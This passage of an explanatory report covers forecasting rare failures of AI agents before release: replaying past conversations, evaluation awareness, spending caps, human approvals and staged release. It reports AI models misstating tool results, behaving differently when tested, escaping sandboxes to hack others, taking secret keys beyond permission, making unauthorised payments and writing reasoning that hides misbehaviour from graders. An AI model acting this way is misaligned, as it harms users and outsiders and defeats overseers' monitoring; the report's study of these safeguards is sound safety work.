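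Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such changes. They suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real requests arrive. That should work better for ordinary customers, whose requests mostly change little from month to month, than for attackers.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures fall on the line, instead of changing the forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Their first attempt with the toxic prompts ruined the models, which replied mostly with asterisks. After a gentler version, the model could still answer normally, and the squared error was about threefold lower.

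### Rarer harms and the judge's mistakes

All these methods need a program to judge whether answers are harmful, and the rarer the harm, the more accurate that judge has to be. If a model answers harmfully once in a million times and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. As in an ordinary test, these methods will also miss any harm that the judge can't recognise, such as a fraudulent invoice reminder that reads like an honest one.

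Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoided the problem by studying events that need no judge, such as whether a given word appears in a text. They could check their estimates, down to one in a billion, against true probabilities worked out separately. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, rather than steering its internal activity, so they needed no examples of the event to start. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, including the computing used for training.

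The method's advantage over ordinary sampling shrank for more complicated events. When a text had to contain three given words in any order, the method was at most 11 times as efficient, and for four of the five combinations tested it was less efficient. Planning and carrying out a fraud is much more complicated than using three words, so the method may not help there.

Other researchers are trying to avoid using an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to become harmful. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a model's internal numbers, which outside evaluators often can't get. It also points out that replaying past conversations,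 another way to estimate failure rates, loses precision when failures are rare enough.

### From single answers to full runs

Yang and colleagues say agents are the reason for their work, citing examples such as deleting a company's database, but their longest texts had 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues leave agents and longer conversations to future work. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the straight-line forecast to complete runs of an agent, but that agent was a small program that moved around a grid avoiding traps and used no language model.

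Importance sampling gets harder as runs get longer, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its tokens. If every token is 1 per cent more likely under the original model than under the less safe version, the weight is about 1.6 after 50 tokens and about 440 million after 2,000. Real differences partly cancel out, but the weights still tend to vary more as runs get longer, until one or two runs determine the estimate. The tester would also have to let a deliberately unsafe agent use tools. That requires a very secure sandbox, since OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs even though nobody had made them unsafe on purpose.

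The straight-line forecast would be easier to adapt. A task's elicitation probability could be the share of repeated runs that end in harm, such as a payment to a stranger, which a program can check in the sandbox's records. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a fixed sentence in one pass, but a tester would have to estimate this share by running the agent many times. A hundred runs on each of 1,000 tasks would cost $10,000 at ten cents a run. A task with a one-in-10,000 chance of harm would still show no failures 99 per cent of the time, and fitting the forecast's line requires ten tasks with scores above zero. Jones and colleagues had this problem even with short answers. For some substances, fewer than ten requests had produced any harmful answers after 100 attempts each, so they had to increase the attempts to 500.

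## Can past conversations predict how often a new model will misbehave?

Jones and colleagues suggested building tests from past usage, because a forecast is more reliable when the test requests resemble the ones users will send. OpenAI has done this on a large scale with deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations with an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so about half the forecasts were between two-thirds and one and a half times the rate OpenAI later measured in real use.

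The method works best when a new model takes over an existing job. It gives much less information about an agent that has just received a payment card, because there is no past use of the card to replay.

### How a replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps. The developer first picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It deletes everything after each chosen message. A shortened conversation might contain a student's question about the French Revolution, the old model's answer, and a follow-up asking for three books on the subject.

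The new model then writes the next reply. It might list three real books, or it might invent one.

In the third step, a program searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The developer adds any that matter to its list, writes instructions for an AI grader to recognise each kind, and finalises those instructions before counting the replies that the grader flags. If the grader flags 12 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.

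After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the counts with the forecasts. Few safety tests can be checked this way. A score of 90 per cent on a set of difficult prompts, for example, doesn't predict how many failures will occur after release, so counting them can't show that the score was wrong.

A replay covers only one reply per conversation. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

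### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four versions of GPT-5. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to false claims of having finished a task. They forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour by replaying users' conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

The researchers compared the replays with a test OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54 per cent). The cases come from three releases and cover only banned content, such as harassment, because OpenAI had no difficult prompts for other kinds of misbehaviour.

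Thirteen cases is a small sample. Also, three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremist content, where neither the old model nor the new one failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Even so, the replays were right in five of the cases where the difficult prompts were wrong, and they were never wrong where the difficult prompts were right.

The next table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including some of the best and the worst. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

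| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Helping with other illegal acts | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Stating as fact something its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

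In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was that this behavior would nearly disappear, but its frequency more than tripled.

Overall, the replays did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but their average score was slightly worse. The researchers point out that many rates barely changed, so the old rate was already a good prediction. The replays were closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less.

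This defence is reasonable, because a developer mainly needs warning of large changes. But the developer has several forecasts of large changes, such as a tripling in false reports about tools and a steep fall in calculator hacking, and can't tell which are right until after release.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the largest errors remained. They therefore came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They have since fixed the difference they think was mainly responsible. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better.

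The researchers filed their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the replay software and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows the April predictions. These are a fair test of the method, since nobody yet knew the outcomes, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The March predictions were more accurate than those based on the difficult prompts for seven of nine kinds of banned content, which could be due to chance. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also corrected two mistakes in the comparisons, both of which had favoured the replays.

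There is less evidence that a replay can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers concluded afterwards that their search program would have found it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT across these releases, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of how well the program would find something rarer.

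OpenAI has already published forecasts of this kind for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.056 per cent of the model's replies would break OpenAI's harassment rules if no other safeguard stopped them. OpenAI also warned that some of its estimates had significant biases.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

Replays may also reduce evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), which is a problem for most other tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, it will fail less often in the test than with customers.

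Ordinary tests are very easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own runs and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of ordinary test runs, depending on the group of tests. It mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

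A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested unless prompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of being evaluated. These appeared in 26.8 per cent of runs in a set of tests for scheming, 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 0.007 per cent of replayed ones.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more often and got inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem changed how often models complied with harmful requests by altering the internal activity associated with this awareness. Bharadwaj describes similar findings by the company Goodfire and Britain's AI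 Security Institute that newer downloadable models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

Other experiments have found little or no effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed awareness of being tested in two models, and neither became more inclined to preserve itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about being tested. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in downloadable models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. All these results could be correct, because the size and direction of the effect seem to depend on the model and the behaviour.

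Awareness of being tested could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the British institute in which GPT-6 Astra faced simulated hacking challenges that appeared to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the challenge, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software projects. It often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody would be harmed, the test overstates what it would do to real projects, but the institute has not settled whether that was the reason.

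A model can behave differently in tests without mentioning that it is being tested, so testers can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams describe models trained to use type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. The researchers then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller model used them 65 points more often.

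A model's frequent awareness of being tested can also lead an outside evaluator to distrust its own results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined, for the same reason, to judge whether a leading model was misaligned.

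A developer should therefore give little weight to a low failure rate from a test that the model can easily recognise as a test. Replayed chats are better because they contain few clues that the model is being tested, so their results depend much less on how this dispute is resolved.

### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. Suppose the old agent searched a company's files, deleted two of them and emailed a report. The new agent can't do the task without working tools, but with them it may delete real files or email real people, which is the harm the replay is meant to predict.

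OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. Some sandboxes built from invented tasks also do this, but the replay can draw on records of what really happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the imitating model has access to what each tool returned in the original run, so it can return the same result for the same call. It also has a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

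The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. They showed another model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The model wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra records and 49.5 per cent with them, about the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real runs.

That agreement shows that the simulator can imitate a model's known past. Forecasting a new model is harder, because it may do things that no earlier model tried, and the records won't contain the results. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra in the same kind of work, the judge chose the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time. This is still fairly close to guessing, but the judge seems to have found some clues.

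Astra may also have noticed signs that the runs were simulated. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original runs. The original runs came from a mixture of older models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between Astra and those models. Still, the reassuring results for replayed chats may not hold for replayed agent runs.

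The simulation covered 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI counted serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 runs by Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's runs, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a running service's secret key without permission and used it to read Slack messages. Leaving out tasks in which either model showed awareness made little difference to the comparison.

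These counts rely on graders that read the model's reasoning, and that reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour. A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could leave graders less evidence of misbehaviour. In one comparison, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 23.2 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family.

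### Forecasts by outsiders

Companies keep user conversations private, so regulators and universities usually can't run these replays. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who used ChatGPT for free and agreed to share them. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five of the company's models and compared the results with private data.

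The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. In a separate comparison, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports average errors of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

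WildChat is least useful for predicting agents' misbehaviour. Six kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, are closely connected with agents' work, and the prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

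Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 checked the models' replies for any misbehaviour. For the 11 models that researchers had also ranked with Petri, Anthropic's program for inventing difficult test conversations, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Petri is designed to find much more serious misbehaviour, so the agreement may mean that ordinary chats reveal a model's general tendency to misbehave. It may also mean that common minor faults largely determine both rankings. GPT-5.4 could have favoured OpenAI's models, and repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge doesn't rule this out, because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

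Outsiders can use WildChat to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, but they can't check the forecast because only the company has the model's conversations from after release.

### What a replay misses in an email and payment agent

Suppose the email-and-payment assistant has been in use for a year and its developer wants to install a new model. Replaying the year's real requests, inboxes and tool results with the new model might give a useful forecast of how often it will send something the user didn't approve. This is probably the situation that suits the method best, although nobody seems to have published a test of it.

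The main study excluded conversations from business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI's own staff, and the programming interface that other companies use to build products. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Many email assistants run through the programming interface, and a careful fraudster would probably choose a temporary chat or refuse permission. The study's accurate forecast for help with non-violent illegal acts therefore applies to people who made such requests in ordinary chats. The forecast also counts replies rather than emails sent or money lost.

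When a tool is new, the developer has no past conversations in which the assistant used it. If the developer adds the payment card next month, last month's records will show users asking about prices and invoices, but not the assistant deciding whether to pay. OpenAI had this problem with "dots", its always-on agents, which read email and can act without waiting for a request, so it used invented tasks and records from its own employees. In one test, it ran a dot 100 times with 500 simulated emails each time, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. But one automated attacker wrote all of them, and by the rule of three, 100 runs without a successful attack show only that probably fewer than 3 per cent of runs would fail.

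OpenAI also measured unauthorised payments in simulated offices. Astra made them at a rate of 4.3 per cent, even with instructions about when to ask for approval. OpenAI wrote the tasks to be confusing, so this rate is far too high to be a forecast for ordinary customers, but it shows that a careful model can still spend money without permission.

In a replay, the old model also wrote everything before the final reply, including any notes and earlier emails. In AI Village, one agent misread a charity's reply, and the error entered the agents' notes and led to dozens of false claims. If the new model tended to write false notes and the old one didn't, each replay would begin with accurate notes and miss most of the damage. Mistakes can also become more likely over a long series of tasks. When OpenAI gave dots a first task, several related ones and then a final task, the agent moderately overstepped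 its instructions in 8.6 per cent of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7 per cent with ten.

Attackers cause a different kind of error, because they react to the new model. Criminals wrote the hostile emails in last month's inboxes for last month's assistant. If the new model resists those emails, the replay will predict few successful attacks, but that prediction will hold only until someone finds an email that works. Fraudsters who use the assistant themselves will also reword requests that it refuses, while the replay keeps their old wording. And because the grader judges each conversation separately, it would probably pass every chat from an operation like the Chinese dating apps.

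Even without attackers, users' habits change. For the typical kind of misbehaviour in the main study, the rate varied more over a single model's life than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's product updates may explain part of this. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which should help with gradual changes but not with a new scam.

Rare harms are the hardest to forecast. OpenAI says that its replays can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If an assistant completes a million runs a month and writes 20 replies in each, harm at that rate would occur about 100 times a month. The researchers propose combining replays with statistical methods for estimating rare failures, which might lower the limit, but they have not yet done so. With simple counting, a replay that regenerates one reply in each of a million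 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million replies. The assistant in this example would still fail that way about twice a month, and each failure could be as serious as emptying a customer's bank account.

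## How should an agent be released when its failures cannot be forecast exactly?

A developer can limit the harm from failures it can't predict by capping the damage each one can do. Even if the email-and-payment assistant passes 3,000 test runs without a failure, about 1,000 of its million runs a month could still go wrong. If each run can spend at most $100, customers would directly lose no more than $100,000 from those failures. With a $5,000 cap, they could lose $5 million. The developer can work out both figures without knowing which runs will fail or why.

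Caps work less well against spam, criminals with many accounts, and harm that can't be measured in money. The usual safeguard in these cases is to have a person approve the action first, but people often approve actions they should refuse.

### Spending caps

The calculation is simple:

largest direct loss = failed runs × cap per run

The $100 cap is fixed, but the number of failed runs is still partly a forecast. The figure of 1,000 comes from a clean test and holds only while real use resembles that test. If a new attack hijacked every run, losses could reach $100 million even with the cap.

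A monthly budget for each customer limits losses more firmly than the per-run cap alone. If a customer starts 20 runs a month and the assistant fails every time, that customer could lose $2,000 a month under the per-run cap. Adding a $200 monthly budget lowers the most that customer could lose to $200. With 50,000 such customers, it lowers the worst case to $10 million a month in total.

The payment software has to enforce these limits, because a model may ignore an instruction. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) draws this lesson from the OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's email.

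A low cap also blocks useful purchases, such as a $300 flight. The developer can let users approve larger payments, one at a time or in advance.

### How payment schemes record consent

Some new payment schemes store the user's limits in a form that shops and payment companies can check. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. The standard stores the user's consent as a "mandate", a digitally signed record that reveals any later tampering.

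A user who is present at the checkout sees the final basket and signs a mandate for that purchase. A user who will be away signs an "open" mandate, which sets conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The agent first shows how it has interpreted the request, and the user confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint. When the agent finds tickets, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against the user's conditions.

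Those conditions can include a maximum for each payment, a total budget, a list of permitted payees, a limit on how often the agent may buy, and a range of dates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code to run the checks and the consent screen, so a hijacked agent cannot use persuasion to get past them. It also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

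The agent still drafts the terms that the user signs, so if it has misunderstood the request, or a planted instruction has misled it, the user has to notice the mistake on the consent screen. Developers could also confuse the units. The documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples is 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program wrote a $100 limit in cents and another read it as dollars, the limit would become $10,000.

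Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment* describes a narrower permission in another scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The permission is a payment token that works once, with one merchant, for one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. Each request for a token must include a fraud warning score, but the only type of score the protocol lists is for card testing, in which criminals try stolen card numbers to see which ones work. That score may help catch a stolen card, but isn't designed to detect a hijacked agent.

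Mastercard is working with Google on a similar tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Such records should help settle disputes about what a user agreed to, but they don't prove that the user read the terms, and they cover purchases, not emails.

### Many accounts, stolen cards and harm without a price

Spending caps are weakest against deliberate misuse, because a criminal can open more accounts. MailChannels' *Cloudflare and Stripe Have an Abuse Problem* discusses a service through which agents can buy web addresses and hosting, with a default cap of $100 a month per provider. MailChannels, which sells email delivery and has an interest in the subject, accepts that the cap controls fraud but says the cap does not control abuse. An attacker can get around it with stolen cards, "mule" accounts in other people's names, or many small agents working in parallel.

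Even one capped account can be used to do a lot of harm if the crime is cheap. Czybik's team paid three cents per personalised phishing email, and at that price $100 would buy more than 3,300.

A developer can limit messages, for instance by letting each account write to 20 new people a day. But MailChannels describes an attacker with fifty accounts, each running at 90 per cent of its limit. With a limit of 20, those accounts could reach 900 new people a day without breaking the rule. The same limit would have stopped only four of the 24 thank-you emails that one AI Village agent sent on its first day. Sending limits reduce the number of unwanted messages, but they don't distinguish between wanted and unwanted ones, so unwanted messages within the limit still go out.

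Some of the damage falls on people with no connection to the sender. Email providers judge messages partly by the record of the computer that sent them, and many businesses share these computers. MailChannels warns that if one customer sends spam, providers may block the others too.

Other harms involve no money or spam. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that an agent removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request, and could not reverse the removal. That customer had never agreed to deal with the agent. A spending cap would not have helped, because the agent didn't need to pay for anything.

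### Identity checks and monitoring

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. If the developer verified the person behind each account and applied the sending limit to that person, the attacker's 50 accounts would share one allowance of 20 new recipients a day. To get 50 allowances, the attacker would need 50 identities, which are harder to obtain than 50 email addresses, though criminals can buy or steal them. The checks also take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy.

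*Comment on Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights spam and other online abuse, recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named person responsible for it. MailChannels wants that identity to follow an agent from one company to the next. At present, the companies that supply a phishing site's address, hosting and email may each see only one new customer who has done nothing wrong.

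Monitoring across accounts can catch some of the criminals who pass the identity checks. For example, a program could detect when a hundred accounts that appear to be small shops send invoice reminders with the same payment link.

Monitoring also limits how long a failure lasts. If a hostile email hijacks 40 assistants an hour and takes $100 from each, stopping it after two hours limits the loss to $8,000, compared with $192,000 after two days. MailChannels says that even fast abuse teams take hours to act on a report, while an agent can set up a site, use it and abandon it in less time.

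The developer may therefore need software that acts before a person has reviewed the agent's behaviour. M3AAWG suggests "circuit breakers" that cut off an agent's access to critical systems, and automatic alerts when an agent crosses a preset threshold, such as too many failed actions. It also warns against severe automatic responses to unusual but harmless behaviour. For example, a shop's first Christmas mailing may look very much like a burst of spam.

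### Do people read what they approve?

The developer can make the agent wait for a person's approval before it takes actions that are hard to undo. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from programming, where agents may ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

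Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. To find out whether they are, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

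Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

People also added very little to the automated check. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. If the two had failed independently, people would have caught about 16. As with separately written programs, some cases seem to be hard for both people and the automated check.

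Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own work. They might have been more careful if asked to approve a £400 payment to a stranger from their own account. Still, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found related problems among real users. It examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

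A study closer to the email-and-payment assistant gave better but still worrying results. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second had a model review the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

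The group that set rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Yan's figures imply that about 60 per cent went through, compared with about 40 per cent in the group that reviewed every action. Members of the rule-setting group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then often approved the unwanted actions. People did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, perhaps because they saw at most 18 prompts, in plain language.

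Some prompts leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. In Alhindi's accounts department, the next payment to the hijacked supplier would have shown a familiar name, a genuine invoice and the correct amount. To judge the payment, the user would have needed to know that an agent had changed the bank details earlier.

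Refusing an action may not prevent its result either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission.

These results favour making only a few approval requests and describing the consequences in each. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. They may have rejected some plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were evidently reading them. A useful prompt from the assistant might show that this supplier's bank account changed on Tuesday. The developer could also hold the first payment to any new account for a day to give the user or the monitoring software time to cancel it.

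### Staged release with stopping rules

In a staged release, the developer starts with few users and low limits and raises both as evidence accumulates. A plan for the assistant might look like this.

| Stage | Runs | Cap per run | Direct loss if 1 run in 1,000 fails | Direct loss if every run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and volunteers | 3,000 | $20 | $60 | $60,000 |
| Invited customers | 30,000 | $50 | $1,500 | $1.5 million |
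| First public month | 300,000 | $100 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Full release, each month | 1,000,000 | $100 | $100,000 | $100 million |

The developer also needs to decide in advance when to stop. If it accepts one unauthorised payment in 10,000 runs, it should expect about three in the second stage, and it could stop at the eighth. If the true rate is acceptable, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 1 per cent. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the eighth failure will probably come after about 8,000 runs, well before the stage ends.

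A fair threshold is much harder to set once failures have begun. By the eighth unauthorised payment, the developer will have paying customers and probably an explanation for each failure. Raising the threshold to 12 at that point would be like repeating a failed test until the agent passes. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* proposes rules that block a release even if the agent's average score is high, and treats missing evidence as a reason to block it. M3AAWG says that someone outside the team that built a high-risk agent should also approve its deployment.

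A stage also has to last long enough for people to notice failures. A customer may not notice a wrong payment until the monthly card statement arrives, so a two-week pilot with no complaints may have ended too soon.

Anthropic released its automated check in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview for one type of customer in March. The company made the check available to all users of its coding agent in July and the default on several plans in August. It also set a stopping rule for each session, under which the agent goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. The August announcement gives no failure rate at which Anthropic would withdraw the feature.

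### What governments advised in 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), government guidance written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also favours a gradual approach. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, give each agent the fewest permissions its task needs, widen its access in phases, and reduce that access if the agent fails. A person should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

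Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in May. According to TechInformed's summary, it recommended starting with limited pilots, avoiding long-lived passwords and keys, and planning for loss of control. After the waiting-list incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals, too, to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions.

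On a strict reading, this guidance would rule out the email-and-payment assistant for many users, since an inbox is full of sensitive information. The guidance also relies heavily on human approval, which the experiments suggest is a weak safeguard when people have to give it often.

### Is limited release the best test, or an experiment on strangers?

One view is that a limited release is the best test, because misuse only shows up in real use. Good evidence supports this. The six agencies acknowledge that many evaluations only partially capture real conditions. Red-teamers cannot measure how many criminals will sign up, a sandbox has no real recipients to annoy, and a replay has no record of a tool that nobody has used yet.

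The opposing view is that such a release tests a product on people who never agreed to take part, and that some of the harm is permanent. Even when a customer accepts the terms of a pilot, the strangers who receive its emails have no chance to accept or refuse them. Neither the customer who lost a place on the waiting list nor Rob Pike had a say.

Learning from real use is easiest to justify when failures are fairly common, are noticed quickly, and affect customers who have agreed to the risk and whom the developer can repay. For example, if an assistant sometimes buys the wrong train ticket, the developer can set aside money for refunds, track the failure rate, and improve the assistant. Sandbox tests would probably miss many of the odd requests that cause such mistakes.

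The objection is strongest for harm that is severe, permanent or likely to fall on outsiders, such as publishing someone's medical records or sending a false accusation to their employer. When such harm is rare, a pilot will probably end before a single case occurs, so the developer will have exposed people to the risk and learned almost nothing about it. Claire Lebarz, a technology executive quoted in TechInformed, says that permissions and approvals are "runtime containment, not tests". For this kind of harm, the developer needs both containment and tests before putting outsiders at risk.

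Deliberate misuse is the hardest case because real criminals reveal methods that testers haven't thought of, but their victims are almost always outsiders. A small pilot avoids most of the harm but also reveals little about these methods, since the developer chooses the customers and attackers have little reason to study a product that few people use.

The developer can learn much about unintended emails without involving strangers by letting the assistant work on customers' real inboxes but saving every outgoing message as a draft. The drafts would show how often the assistant invents a claim or writes to someone it shouldn't, and nobody outside would receive one unless a customer chose to send it. They would not show how recipients react, which the AI Village organisers also misjudged. The developer would therefore still need to start with a few messages and stop when people complain.

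## When does the law treat misuse or failure as foreseeable?

If a release harms someone despite being careful and staged, and the victim sues for negligence, a court will ask whether the developer should have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable care to prevent it. British and American judges generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A developer is therefore unlikely to escape liability just by showing that nobody could have predicted which run of the agent would go wrong. It has a better defence if the harm was very rare and hard to prevent.

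Judges worked out these rules in cases about oil spills, paraffin lamps and stolen yachts, and have barely begun to apply them to AI agents. The most prominent dispute so far is California's lawsuit over a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but is not suing for negligence.

### The type of harm and the way it happens

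In 1951 the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire, and caused serious damage. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the operators did not have to pay for the fire damage. They could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but the court treated fire as a different type of damage.

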